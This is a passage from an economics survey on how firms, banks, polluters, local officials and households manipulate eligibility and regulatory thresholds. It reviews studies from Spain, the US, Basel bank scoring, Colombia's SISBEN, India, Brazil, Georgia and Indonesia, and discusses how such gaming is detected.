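Spain required outside audits of firms that met two of three conditions for two years running: revenue above €4.75 million, assets above €2.4 million and more than 50 employees. A firm that met all three had to bring down two of them to escape the requirement. Firms did bunch below €4.75 million of revenue, but less than below €6 million. The extra criteria may have reduced the bunching, but the stakes also differed, since an outside audit cost such a firm €10,000 to €30,000 a year. A two-year condition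 also lets a firm avoid the rule by dipping below the cutoff every second year, unless leaving the rule also takes two years.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that Spain set its threshold too high. Firms below it reported taxable profit averaging about 5% of revenue, compared with 6% for firms above it, and this gap persisted among firms much too far from €6 million to have been bunching. They estimate that monitoring smaller firms as well would bring substantial gains. Firms would presumably cluster below a lower threshold too, but if the estimate is right, the extra compliance would outweigh the distortion.

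### Acquisitions priced below the reporting line

In the United States, the parties to a merger must notify the competition authorities before completing it if the price of the company is above a threshold. The buyer and the seller negotiate that price as a single number, so it is easier to adjust than revenue, which is the sum of many separate sales.

A deal below the threshold for antitrust scrutiny can still harm competition. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, studied drug companies that buy a smaller rival and then stop developing its product. They found that an acquired drug project was less likely to continue if it overlapped with the buyer's existing products, especially if the buyer faced little competition or its patents had many years to run. The 2019 version of the study conservatively estimates that about 6% of acquisitions in the sample were killer acquisitions.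 These deals disproportionately fell just below the threshold.

That pattern is more worrying than harmless deals clustering under the cutoff to save on paperwork, because the deals the rule was meant to catch were over-represented among those that escaped it. Price is also a poor indicator of harm in such cases, because a young company with a promising drug and no sales may be cheap to buy.

*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* looked at mergers more generally and found about 40% more deals than expected just below the U.S. cutoff, the same excess as in the invented example. These deals tended to involve private companies and to include payments that depended on later results, extra compensation for the target's managers, such as a job after the sale, and extended liability insurance for its directors. Such terms can compensate a seller without raising the stated price.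 The CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of the same title (2021) adds that the deals carried lower premiums. Profit margins and product prices rose at the buyers and their competitors, which is consistent with weaker competition, though deals with such terms may differ from other deals in other ways.

*Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* reports that in fiscal year 2020, American authorities investigated only about 8.4% of the notified deals that were within $50 million above the cutoff. It also cites research by Wollmann showing that mergers between competitors increased sharply after the United States raised the cutoff in 2001. This is stronger evidence that firms respond to the cutoff than a cluster of deals just below it at one moment, because it shows behaviour changing when the cutoff moved. An agency that raises a cutoff to reduce its workload therefore can't assume that the newly exempt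 cases will stay as harmless as before.

### Banks at the end of the year

Firms that cannot permanently lower an indicator may be able to lower it on the date it is measured. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, scores the largest banks each year to find those whose failure could threaten the whole financial system. For each of 12 indicators, such as total size, cross-border lending and the volume of derivatives, the Committee calculates the bank's share of the total for all banks in its sample. The score is the weighted average of these shares. A bank that reaches 130 basis points, or 1.3%, goes on the list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) and has to hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. Each further 100 basis points puts it in a higher bucket with a larger requirement.

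Ten of the 12 indicators, with almost 87% of the weight, used figures from the last day of the bank's financial year. *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) reconstructed approximate scores for every quarter from 2014 to early 2020, using supervisory data on 166 banks in the European Union. At year end, scores fell by an average of about 5 basis points across the whole sample and nearly 20 among G-SIBs, with falls of more than 70 at some G-SIBs.

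Without these dips, up to 13 banks would have faced stricter treatment in at least one year, three by joining the list and ten by moving to a higher bucket. Most of the affected banks were therefore avoiding a cutoff between buckets, where the savings are usually smaller, which illustrates the drawback of having several cutoffs. The estimated relief for the 13 banks together was more than €31 billion of capital a year. The count depends on assumptions about banks outside the EU, whose quarterly figures the researchers could not see. But banks also shrink their balance sheets at the end of other quarters, so comparing quarter-ends probably understates the dip.

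Because the researchers could follow each bank through the year, they could see which banks' scores moved, which a density test can't show. They still had to establish why, since taxes, deposit insurance contributions and customers' year-end habits could all shrink a balance sheet in December. But G-SIBs with less capital to spare cut their scores by more than other G-SIBs did. Some G-SIBs also had a national capital requirement at least as high as the global one, so a lower global score would not have reduced the capital they had to hold. These banks behaved no differently from other large banks that report to the Committee. Customers' habits alone can't easily explain both findings. Naylor, Corrias and Welz, in a working paper from a Basel Committee work stream, likewise conclude that banks' attempts to lower their capital requirements contribute significantly to the dips.

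Window dressing can also affect banks that don't do it, because the score measures each bank against the others. Naylor (2024) notes that window dressing by only a few banks can change everyone's capital requirements. For example, if a bank has 1.28% of total activity, just below the cutoff, and other banks cut their year-end figures enough to lower the total by 2%, its share rises to 1.31% and it goes on the list.

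The obvious remedy is to measure more often. ECB (2023) suggested using averages of higher-frequency data, and the Basel Committee consulted on replacing year-end values with averages over the reporting year, as Finadium reported. Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research on American banks, which found that a shift towards quarterly averages undid much of the window dressing of capital ratios. Three financial industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, objected that the Committee's proposal did not rest on robust evidence of window dressing. Their members would bear the cost of more frequent reporting and possibly of higher capital requirements, but the associations are right that a year-end dip can have several causes. Garcia and colleagues answer that the cause matters less than the result, because a score based on an unusual day misstates the bank's importance whatever caused the dip.

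The Basel Committee published its final amendments on window dressing in October 2026 and opened a consultation on the wider scoring method (BIS, *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework*, 2026). Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculates that raising the reporting threshold to €350 billion would cut the number of additional reporting banks by 60%. This would save those banks some work, but checking for bunching at a threshold requires data from both sides of it, and a reporting threshold removes the data from below.

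### Clean air on monitored days

Eric Zou found a similar use of timing in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), a study of air quality in the United States. Under the federal Clean Air Act, many monitoring stations took readings only once every six days, on a schedule known in advance. Satellite data, which did not depend on that schedule, showed that the air over monitored areas was significantly worse on days when the stations took no reading, especially when a city was at high risk of violating the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

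The air was cleaner on monitored days, so no one had to falsify a reading, and even a perfect audit of the monitoring stations would have found nothing wrong. Averaging the readings would not have helped, because they all came from monitored days. The agency would have to measure continuously or on days that polluters can't predict.

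## When local officials run the test in Colombia, India and Brazil

Spanish firms and European banks changed their own figures for their own benefit, but a household that takes a proxy means test has less control over its score. A municipal employee visits the home, fills in the form and enters the answers into a computer, and that employee often works for a mayor who wants votes. The national ministry still chooses the indicator and the cutoff, but local officials can lower scores to please voters, sell places to families that don't qualify, or stop enforcing the rules before an election.

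### Colombia's Census of the Poor

In the early 1990s, Colombia's government began directing more of its social spending to the poor, and it built a proxy means test called SISBEN to identify them. SISBEN used a survey, the Census of the Poor, to score each family from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families that scored 47 or less could get subsidised public health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the answers and scores of about 18 million people in urban areas, roughly 40% of the population, from 1994 to 2003.

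The score drew on about 24 questions. Here is an invented household, scored with the real weights from Camacho and Conover's web appendix:

| Component | Answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | Piped water, toilet connected to a sewer, rubbish collection | 17.36 |
| Housing | Brick walls, zinc roof without a ceiling, tiled floor, up to three basic appliances | 19.52 |
| Demographics | Some children, about half the family employed, crowded rooms, income per person about 30% of the minimum wage | 5.65 |
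| Education and work | Main earner finished primary school and is self-employed without social security; average schooling of 4 to 5 years | 6.44 |
| Score | | 48.97 |

This household doesn't qualify. If the form recorded a cement floor instead of tiles, the score would be 46.80 and the household would qualify. One false answer is enough to change the result, without anyone altering the score itself.

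The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the program that calculated the scores, intending both as safeguards. Municipalities did nearly everything else. They decided when to run the survey, sent interviewers door to door in the poorer neighbourhoods and processed the answers.

Local officials in Colombia often conducted the interviews around elections. Between 1994 and 1997, the number of interviews spiked before mayoral elections, most noticeably in 1997. Many people thought an interview was enough to get benefits, so a mayor could please voters by sending interviewers to their homes. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt, and the distribution of scores in those years shows nothing unusual at the eligibility cutoff of 47.

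Sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, many more families scored just below 47 than just above it. In the density test, the estimated drop at the cutoff was close to zero in every year through 1997. In 1998 it was more than ten times the largest earlier estimate, and by 2001 about twenty times. The spikes in interviews before elections disappeared at about the same time.

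### What the false records looked like

Spanish tax inspectors couldn't tell which firms reporting less than €6 million in revenue were hiding some of it. But Camacho and Conover had every answer on every form, so they could look for the false records.

They first recalculated the scores from the answers. The results matched the recorded figures for more than 99% of households on housing and utilities, 97.5% on education and 88.6% on demographics. Most of the demographic mismatches came from the minimum wage, which the data-entry worker had to type into the program and may have got wrong. The distribution of recalculated scores dropped at 47, as the recorded one did, so in most places the answers were already false when the program added them up, and checking only the arithmetic would have missed nearly all of the manipulation.

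A few municipalities used cruder methods. The formula's weights have up to four decimal places and almost never add up to a whole number, yet four municipalities in one region recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced. These scores averaged 20, and all were below the cutoff. Eight municipalities accounted for most of the suspicious scores of exactly zero, which they gave to 14,354 families.

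The researchers then searched for copied answers. They marked every family whose four component scores all matched those of another family in the same municipality and month, then flagged the places and months where such matches were most common. This identified about 415,000 people, 91% of whom were interviewed after 1997. Of the same group, 97% scored below the cutoff of 47, compared with about half the respondents in a 1993 national household survey. Honest similarities between neighbours would not put nearly everyone below the cutoff, though they can produce some matches, and a method that flags the most repetitive records will always flag something.

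One municipality reported interviewing some 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had the same recorded schooling, earnings and possessions, and all scored 31. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker had handled the forms. Families copying from their neighbours could not have done this, and an interviewer selling answers door to door could hardly have hidden it from the office. A density test at the cutoff of 47 would have missed it because 31 is far below the cutoff. The test detects officials who lower scores by just enough, so less careful officials can escape it.

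Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed over the whole period, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified according to survey data. They put the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget, which they describe as a back-of-the-envelope figure. The copied records account for at most a seventh of the estimate, and the rest depends on how well household surveys capture the true distribution of scores.

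### Other explanations for the drop at 47

The formula itself might produce more scores just below 47 than just above. Camacho and Conover counted all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump there or anywhere else. (This treats all combinations as equally likely, which they aren't.)

Colombia also had a recession in 1999, when the economy shrank by 4.2%. A recession would make many families poorer, but there is no reason its effect would stop at a score of 47. The researchers applied the formula to separate national surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which respondents had nothing to gain from a low score, and the distribution of scores was smooth at the cutoff each time.

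There is also little evidence for a third explanation, that officials got better at finding the poor or surveyed neighbourhoods in order of wealth. Within municipalities, the mix of richer and poorer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant over time, and the municipalities that ran interviews later were not significantly poorer or richer than those that ran them early. Better targeting would in any case move the whole distribution to the left without creating a cliff at one number.

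Households may have lied too. There were stories of families hiding their possessions or borrowing children for the interview. Camacho and Conover don't rule this out, but argue that it can't explain why the drop appeared right after officials learned the formula. Their argument is mostly convincing, though an official who knew the formula could also have coached families on what to say. The records prove organised fraud in some towns, but it is less certain how much of the three million politicians were responsible for.

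### What a mayor gains from a lower score

Camacho and Conover model a mayor who can win votes in two ways. Interviewing people before the election helps those whose true score is below the cutoff. Lowering scores helps those above it. Both carry a cost, mainly the risk of public exposure, which grows faster the more the mayor does. The best choices for the mayor are

share of scores lowered = k × (1 − F) / c

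share of interviews held before the election = k × F / η

Here F is the share of people below the cutoff, c reflects the cost of cheating, and η (eta) reflects the cost of timing the interviews. The term k is larger when the office is worth more, when voters value the benefit more, and when the race is closer.

If learning the formula halves the cost of cheating, c, the share of scores lowered doubles in the first equation. The second equation's result doesn't change, because it doesn't include c. The release of the formula can therefore explain why the cheating started but not why the election-time interviews stopped. Camacho and Conover attribute the second change to voters learning that they needed a low score, which made an interview alone worth less to them.

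Colombian mayors could help their party's next candidate and run for another office later, so they may still have had a motive even though they could not run for a second consecutive term.

To test the prediction about close races, the researchers measured the gap between the share of interviews scoring within three points below the cutoff and the share within three points above it, in the six months before the mayoral elections of 1997, 2000 and 2003. They then tested whether this gap was larger where the previous election had been closer. A one standard deviation increase in competitiveness was associated with a 0.18 standard deviation increase in the gap, or about 15% of its average. They found no significant relation six to twelve months before the election, or in the same months of the previous year.

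That timing fits vote-seeking well. But the main estimate uses only 132 observations, while the comparison periods have 470 and 480, so the samples differ as well as the dates. In the 2011 published version, Camacho and Conover still report a larger drop at the cutoff where mayoral races were more competitive.

Local scrutiny was associated with slightly less cheating. According to the web appendix, municipalities with more community organisations or more newspaper readers had smaller gaps at the cutoff, but an increase of one standard deviation in either was associated with a gap only about 0.03 standard deviations smaller. Those places also differ in many other ways, so scrutiny may not be the cause, and a ministry shouldn't rely on newspapers in place of its own audits.

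Some of the people whose scores officials lowered may well have needed the insurance. Urban adults who scored exactly 47 in 1993 had 4.8 years of schooling on average and a typical income of about $49 a month per family member, adjusted for local prices. Any such formula excludes many poor households, so a dishonest official could correct some of its mistakes by accident. Camacho and Conover accept that the cheating would be beneficial in those cases, but a mayor looking for votes has no particular reason to pick them.

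### Colombia's later versions

Colombia replaced the system in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. It also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in certain municipalities.

The third version of SISBEN, used in the 2010s, still scored households from 0 to 100, but a programme could set its own cutoff and combine the score with other criteria. *Targeting Social Assistance*, by Londoño-Vélez, Rodríguez and colleagues, describes a university scholarship, launched in October 2014, that required a low SISBEN score. The cutoff was 57.21 in large metropolitan areas, 56.32 in other towns and 40.75 in the countryside. Applicants also needed a high score on the national school-leaving exam, so a mayor who could lower a family's SISBEN score would still have had no control over the other requirement.

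The share of exam takers who fell below the SISBEN cutoffs rose from 45% in 2012 to 65% in 2019, partly because more families had a score at all. The scholarship can't explain all of the increase, which was well under way before the scholarship existed. These totals also don't show how much of the increase came from wider coverage of the poor and how much from lower scores for the same families. When too many students qualified, the government left the SISBEN cutoffs alone and raised the exam cutoff, from 310 points in 2014 to 348 in 2017. The administration elected in 2022 abolished the scholarship.

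### Selling poverty cards in Karnataka

Keeping the formula secret is one response to corrupt officials, but it does not stop an official from ignoring the formula and selling the benefit. In India, a Below Poverty Line (BPL) card gives a household access to subsidised food and several other programmes. Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues (2013), in *Targeting with Agents*, study how to design a proxy means test when the official who hands out these cards may take bribes. With an honest official, the test should use every trait that improves the prediction, but they show that adding traits can make targeting worse when the official is corruptible, because a more accurate rule may be harder to enforce.

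For example, suppose an inspector records households' traits again some months after the official did, and each trait has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of differing for innocent reasons, such as the family having sold a bicycle. If the rule uses one trait, 10% of honest files will show a discrepancy, but with ten traits this rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. A discrepancy then proves very little, and an official who sold a card can blame an honest mistake.

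Now return to the district with 1,000 households, 200 of them poor, and 200 cards to give out. Eighty non-poor households that don't qualify are each willing to pay $20 for a card, and an official loses $50 for each sale that the inspector can prove:

| | One-trait rule | Ten-trait score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor households reached if the official is honest | 100 | 140 |
| Chance that the inspector can prove a sale | 80% | 20% |
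| Expected penalty per card sold | $40 | $10 |
| Cards sold at $20 | 0 | 80 |
| Poor households actually reached | 100 | 84 |

The last figure assumes that buyers take cards from qualifying households at random. Since 70% of those households are poor, 56 poor households lose their place when the official sells 80 cards. With those sales, the ten-trait score does worse than the shorter formula. It would do better if the official sold fewer than 57 cards, or if the penalty were above $100, which would make selling unprofitable. An agency can therefore shorten the formula or strengthen inspections, and the better choice depends on what it can enforce.

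Niehaus and colleagues looked for signs of this trade-off in data on bribes and card allocation in the southern state of Karnataka. If officials fear punishment at all, they should charge less-qualified households more for a card and give cards to fewer of them. Officials did both, but according to *Targeting with Agents*, the effects were weak and officials often broke the rules. The researchers found little sign that this rule-breaking favoured people who were poor in ways the official criteria missed. The actual distribution of cards favoured the poor much less than the rules would have.

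These findings show that conditions necessary for the trade-off were present. They don't show directly that a shorter list of criteria would have worked better in Karnataka, because nobody tested a shorter list in some villages and a longer one in others.

Karnataka's state government was also partly responsible, along with local officials. A performance audit by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the national auditor, found that the state had relaxed many of its own exclusion criteria and issued BPL cards on applicants' declarations without scrutiny. The state came to have more ration cards than its projected number of households.

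Withdrawing cards has proved much harder than issuing them. The Week's *Karnataka identifies 22.63 lakh ineligible BPL cardholders opposition protests* (2024) reports that the state identified about 2.26 million ineligible holders in November 2024. The criteria ruled out government employees, income-tax payers and anyone earning more than 120,000 rupees a year. The government said it was only moving these households to a different category. The opposition marched through Bengaluru. One woman with a newborn daughter learned that her card had been cancelled when she went to the ration shop.

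India's central government has a shorter list of 776,000 "suspicious" beneficiaries in Karnataka, including company directors and people with cards in other states, according to *Karnataka's puzzle* in Deccan Herald. The two counts use different criteria, but both come from comparing the rolls with records that local officials don't control, such as tax files. This comparison is harder to corrupt than a second visit to the house.

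Results also vary widely between Indian states. NCAER (2022), an Indian economic research council, found that the food-ration system missed 2% of eligible households in Chhattisgarh and 71% in Assam. The share of ineligible households that were on the ration lists ranged from 18% in Bihar to 47% in West Bengal. This measure differs from the inclusion error used so far. The states also chose their own criteria, so officials can't account for all of the spread.

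### School attendance and elections in Brazil

Mayors in Brazil have little to gain from stealing from Bolsa Família, the country's main welfare programme, because they never handle the money. The programme pays about 14 million poor families through debit-style cards issued by a government-owned bank. Families register with the municipality, but a federal ministry decides who is eligible.

Local officials can influence a later trigger. A family keeps the benefit only if each school-age child attends at least 85% of school hours every month. The first failure brings a warning, and the second blocks the payment for 30 days. The family loses 60 days of benefits for the third failure and another 60 for the fourth, and a fifth ends its eligibility. Teachers record attendance and school principals compile it, and a principal can mark an absence as justified so that it doesn't count. In some cases,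 municipal governments can also erase a family's record of past failures.

In *The Political Economy of Enforcing Conditional Welfare Programs*, Brollo, Kaufmann and La Ferrara (2014) first asked whether politicians lost votes because of penalties. Under the payment calendar, the date when families learn about a penalty depends on the last digit of their identification number. In the second round of the 2008 mayoral elections, families that had missed the attendance requirement heard about their penalty in the week before the vote if their last digit was from 1 to 5, and in the week after if it was not. By chance, some neighbourhoods therefore had more families who learned of a penalty before the vote.

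Where more families heard before the vote, candidates from the president's party and its coalition did worse. Mayors did not do worse simply for being in office, so voters apparently held the national government responsible. Only cities with more than 200,000 voters can have a second round. That is about 80 of Brazil's roughly 5,570 municipalities, and voters in small towns may behave differently.

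The researchers then looked at enforcement. Overall, mayors from the president's coalition were no more lenient around elections than other mayors, but enforcement weakened around election time among coalition mayors who could run again. To check that other differences between towns didn't explain this, the researchers also compared places where the coalition's candidate had barely won the previous election with places where the candidate had barely lost, and got the same result.

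Excused school absences are a likely explanation. Before elections, politically connected principals excused more of the absences that would otherwise have led to penalties. They didn't have to falsify the attendance figures, because they could decide which reasons for an absence were acceptable.

This manipulation let poor families keep money that the rules would have taken from them, whereas in Colombia it gave benefits to people who were too well off to qualify. But it undermined the purpose of the condition, because Brollo and colleagues find in related work that enforcement raises school attendance, both among families that get a warning and among others who hear about it.

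### How much capture costs the poor

Vivi Alatas and colleagues found that elite capture, in which local leaders obtain benefits for themselves or their relatives, caused only small losses in Indonesia. This may be because leaders don't have many relatives. Suppose that in the district of 1,000 households, 40 non-poor households are related to village leaders. If one in ten non-poor households normally gets in by mistake, four of the 40 do. Doubling their chances would let in four more, out of 200 places.

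A mayor who wants votes needs to favour far more people than that, which is how Colombia could reach an estimated three million. In the Indian state of West Bengal, too, most of the evidence suggests that aid goes to the wrong people mainly because politicians hand out benefits for votes, rather than because of local elites, according to EDI's policy brief *Clientelistic politics and pro poor targeting*.

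Buying votes doesn't always hurt the poor, however. The working paper *Clientelistic politics and pro poor targeting* (2021) followed West Bengal households from 1998 to 2008. Politicians used their discretion for party advantage, and village councils under rival parties suffered severe budget cuts. Benefits still went disproportionately to poorer households and areas, because receiving them influenced poor people's votes more. The division of money between village councils even favoured the poor more than the formula a state commission had recommended. A poor person's vote counts as much as a rich person's and may be easier to win with a small benefit, whereas bribery favours better-off households because they can pay more.

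Bribes also do harm that error rates don't measure, because an eligible household that hands half its benefit to an official still counts as a correct inclusion. A study of who receives benefits could therefore find little capture where officials take a lot of money.

How much this matters for policy depends on the alternative, and the obvious one is to abolish the test and pay everyone the same. Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken argued against this in 2018. According to *Bribes, Bureaucracy and the Case for a Universal Basic Income* (Batabyal, 2026), their argument is that even inaccurate targeting does more good per rupee, because a fixed budget spread over everyone gives each person very little.

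The district example supports their argument. With $10,000 a month, a universal payment gives each of the 1,000 households $10, so the 200 poor ones receive $2,000 in total. The ten-trait score, applied honestly, gives 200 households $50 each, and the 140 poor ones among them receive $7,000. After the official sells 80 cards, 84 poor households still receive $4,200. The universal payment would give the poor more in total only if bribes took more than $26 of each $50 payment to them. But it would also reach the other 116 poor households, which get nothing when the official sells cards.

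Lawson and Spears (2026), in *Redistribution, Rent-Seeking, and the Welfare Effect of a Universal Basic Income*, add bribery to a simple model of targeting in India and find that bribery may be enough to make universal payments the best policy. Batabyal, an economist who didn't take part in the research, describes the model and its results. It uses a national survey of more than 40,000 households and data from Karnataka, where 75% of respondents reported paying a bribe for a below-poverty-line (BPL) card. Without bribery, the model's best policy is a targeted transfer to about 63% of the population, but this version can't explain why so few of the very poorest have cards. When officials can sell a better chance of getting a card, the model fits the data much better and a universal payment becomes the best policy.

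In the model, the richest households pay larger bribes in rupees, but the poorest pay a larger share of their income, up to 8.3% compared with 0.3%. The programme pays out only 2.5% of average income, yet switching to a universal payment is worth as much as a 4.5% rise in consumption for all households. The gain can exceed the programme's size partly because the bribes stop.

The assumption that bribes stop under a universal payment is the weakest part of the argument. A universal payment removes the official who certifies that a family is poor, but someone still has to register people, confirm who they are and get the money to them, and anyone doing these jobs could ask for a fee. Still, BasisPoint Insight's *Why Corruption Makes Universal Basic Income Better Than Targeted Welfares* reports that universal payments remain the best policy even if bribes fall by about 90%. This suggests that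 the result depends heavily on the model's account of who gets a card, as well as on the size of the bribes.

Evidence from one Indian state can't settle the question for countries where officials take less in bribes, and the Indonesian finding concerns a different kind of capture. A government that suspects bribery would learn more by asking recipients what they paid than by estimating its targeting errors again.

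It may also be able to reduce what officials take without giving up the test. In *The Power of Transparency*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2015) ran a large experiment with Indonesia's subsidised rice programme. In some villages, eligible households received a card in the post with information about the programme. Eligible households in those villages received 26% more subsidy and ineligible ones received no less, so less of the subsidy was leaking away before it reached anyone. The evidence suggests that people who knew what they were entitled to bargained harder with local officials.

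## What households know, hide and fail to claim

A welfare ministry that keeps its formula secret from local officials still needs truthful answers from households, and it can't cheaply check what they own. Some families can therefore hide assets to get a better score. Many households don't know how the ministry scores them, and some don't know that they have already qualified, so officials can give them less than they are due.

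### Second interviews in Georgia

Georgia, in the Caucasus, pays poor families through a cash programme called Targeted Social Assistance, which has used a proxy means test since 2015. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, had records of every interview that the country's Social Service Agency held for the test between April 2015 and June 2019. A lower score means a poorer household, and payments fall in steps as the score rises. These are the monthly rates from January 2019, in lari:

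| Score | Per household member | Extra per child | Couple with two children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30,000 | 60 | 50 | 340 |
| 30,001 to 57,000 | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| 57,001 to 60,000 | 40 | 50 | 260 |
| 60,001 to 65,000 | 30 | 50 | 220 |
| 65,001 to 100,000 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Above 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The biggest drop comes at 65,000, where this family loses 120 lari a month, or about $42. Households near that line had an average income of 288 lari.

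When the agency first interviewed households, the distribution of their scores was smooth at 57,000, 60,000 and 65,000. In the final scores, far more households were just below 65,000 than just above it, while the distribution stayed smooth at 57,000 and 60,000.

Some households had a second interview in between. The agency interviews a household again when it learns of a change such as a birth or a new job, but a household that thinks its score is wrong can also request a free interview after a year. About 10% of households just below 65,000 requested one, compared with about 30% of those just above. Interviews that the agency started showed no such jump. This suggests that households caused the bunching, since officials who wanted to do people favours, as in Colombia, could have lowered scores at the first interview.

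McConnell and Millán-Quijano explain the requests with a version of Gary Becker's economic model of crime. A household asks for a new interview if

p(1 − q) × gain − q × loss > C.

Here p is the chance that the interview leads to a higher benefit, q is the chance that the agency catches the household giving false information, and C is the time and trouble involved. A household caught doing this loses all its benefits for at least a year.

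The formula can also explain why households responded at only one of the three lines. About 45% of requests succeeded, so p(1 − q) is about 0.45. Suppose q is 5% (an invented figure) and gains and losses both last a year. If the couple with two children score just above 65,000, they can expect to gain 0.45 × 120 − 0.05 × 100 = 49 lari a month. Just above 57,000, they can expect only 0.45 × 40 − 0.05 × 260 = 5 lari, because they have less to gain and a larger benefit to lose.

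### Honest appeals and hidden livestock

To see how households lowered their scores, McConnell and Millán-Quijano compared the first and last interviews of households that had first scored between 65,000 and 70,000. They used households that the agency had chosen to revisit as a baseline for how much answers change anyway. Recorded livestock fell significantly more among households that had asked for the interview, but recorded land, buildings and housing quality did not. Unlike livestock, land can't be moved out of sight before an inspector arrives.

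According to the study's abstract, households did this mainly by hiding rural assets. But the interview records would look the same if they had sold their livestock, and there was no independent count of the animals to show which happened.

McConnell and Millán-Quijano also treat every request for a new interview as an attempt at manipulation, which is harder to defend. All proxy scores contain errors, and a family wrongly scored just above 65,000 has an honest reason to appeal. Such appeals could produce the drop at 65,000 even if every answer were true. Suppose 1,000 households score just below the line and 1,000 just above, and that 100 of the first group and 300 of the second get a new interview. If their new scores scatter up and down by chance, the group above the line loses 200 more households than the group below, and both gain about the same number back, which leaves fewer households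 just above the line than just below. The missing livestock is better evidence of deception, but a family whose animals had died or been sold would also be more likely to appeal.

The households that responded to the line were more often rural, and somewhat poorer, than others with similar scores. They were 24% more likely to own livestock, 39% more likely to own a cattle shed or granary, and 20% less likely to be in the top third by earned income. Some of the extra money therefore probably went to families the formula had misclassified.

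The estimated cost is 109,266 lari a month, or about $38,000, almost all of it in higher benefits for 403 households. That equals 25% of what the agency had been paying everyone who first scored between 65,000 and 70,000, a narrow band of the programme. McConnell and Millán-Quijano call this a conservative lower bound because it leaves out lost tax revenue. But the higher benefits average about 263 lari for each of the 403 households, and a household of average size gains only about 136 lari by crossing the threshold. Unless many of them fell several bands at once, the estimate looks too high.

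The study also found that women in households that asked for a new interview were later more likely to have formal jobs. The estimated increase in the share employed in every period was 38 percentage points after failed requests and 30 points after successful ones, but only the first is statistically significant. The two estimates are too close together, and both too imprecise, to support McConnell and Millán-Quijano's conclusion that a successful request discourages women from working.

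They would keep the right to appeal because poor families need a way to correct real mistakes. They would also replace the large drop at 65,000 with smaller steps.

### Televisions and SIM cards in Indonesia

A test that counts possessions could also change what people buy. England and Scotland once taxed houses by their number of windows, a visible sign of wealth, and owners boarded windows up. Banerjee and colleagues cite an estimate that Indonesia's proxy means test would work like a tax of about 15% on consumption if households fully understood it.

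To find out whether households respond, the researchers worked with the government to add two questions to the 2015 targeting census. They randomly assigned the questions to each of the country's 34 provinces. The first asked every household about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms in the house, and the second asked about either active SIM cards or a modern toilet. Officials had held meetings in every village to explain that the census would help decide who received benefits. Most of the asset questions in the previous census reappeared in this one, so families could reasonably expect the new questions to return too.

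About six months later, the national statistics agency asked nearly 300,000 households nationwide about all four items in a separate survey that plays no part in awarding benefits. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share of households reporting a flat-screen television was 1.7 percentage points lower. About 11% of households had one, so this was a relative difference of about 15% (16% in the 2018 working paper). The other three questions had no detectable effect, and the television effect had disappeared a year later.

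The researchers used retailers' sales figures to check whether people had really bought fewer televisions. If households in the affected provinces would otherwise have owned 1,000 televisions, about 250 of them bought since the census, they would have had to cut their purchases by 60% to own 150 fewer. The researchers' own calculation gives 61%, but their preferred estimate rules out a fall in sales of more than about 4%. They conclude that at least 96% of the decline came from people not reporting televisions they owned. The figures exclude second-hand sales, but whoever bought a used set should have reported owning it.

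Phone companies' records showed no detectable change in active SIM cards either, but they had only one figure per province each year, which was too little data to rule out a modest fall. The household survey was more precise and ruled out a drop of more than about 3% in the number of SIM cards people reported in 2016.

People denied owning a television but not a SIM card. Banerjee and colleagues recalculated the official formula with each item added and found that denying a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Households couldn't have known these figures, but they may have guessed that a flat-screen television looks like a sign of wealth. A television is also easier to hide than a room or a toilet. SIM cards are easy to hide too, but the average household had about two, so owning one is a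 weak sign of wealth.

The experiment has several limits. None of the four questions ever entered the formula, so no family lost a benefit because of its television, and other families had no such case to learn from. The evidence of misreporting comes from the later survey, because there was nothing to compare the census answers with. Banerjee and colleagues cite Martinelli and Parker's *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program* (2009) for misreporting in a targeting census. That study found that households in Mexico misreported in ways that improved their chances of qualifying. With only 34 provinces, the television result remains statistically significant after a correction for testing four items at once only if the analysis includes control variables.

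The false answers may still do harm outside the welfare system. Governments use such surveys to measure poverty and often to build the next proxy means test, which would then be based on bad data.

### Why the responses differed

The Georgian response was larger and more lasting than the Indonesian one, at least near 65,000. Several conditions differed:

| | Georgia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| What the household knew when it answered again | Its own score and payment | Only which questions the census had asked |
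| Next chance to change the score | On request, after a year | The next census, about three years later |
| Reward for a lower score | 120 lari a month for a family of four just above 65,000 | Uncertain, under a secret formula |
| What changed in the answers | Livestock, but not land | Televisions for a time, but not SIM cards, rooms or toilets |
| Independent data on ownership | None | Television sales and SIM card records |

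Feedback is probably the most important of these. Georgian households showed no visible response at the first interview, when they couldn't tell how close they were to a cutoff. They responded only after the agency gave them a result, and only where a slightly lower score would bring in a lot more money. An Indonesian family that hid its television couldn't know whether this would help, and had to wait years to try again. That may be why the effect faded, although no experiment has varied feedback on its own.

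Both studies found that reported possessions changed, but only the Indonesian one could check whether real possessions changed too, which limits the comparison (see the last row of the table). Georgian families may have sold their animals and lost the milk, meat or income they provided, or they may have just moved them temporarily.

### Rice that eligible households never received

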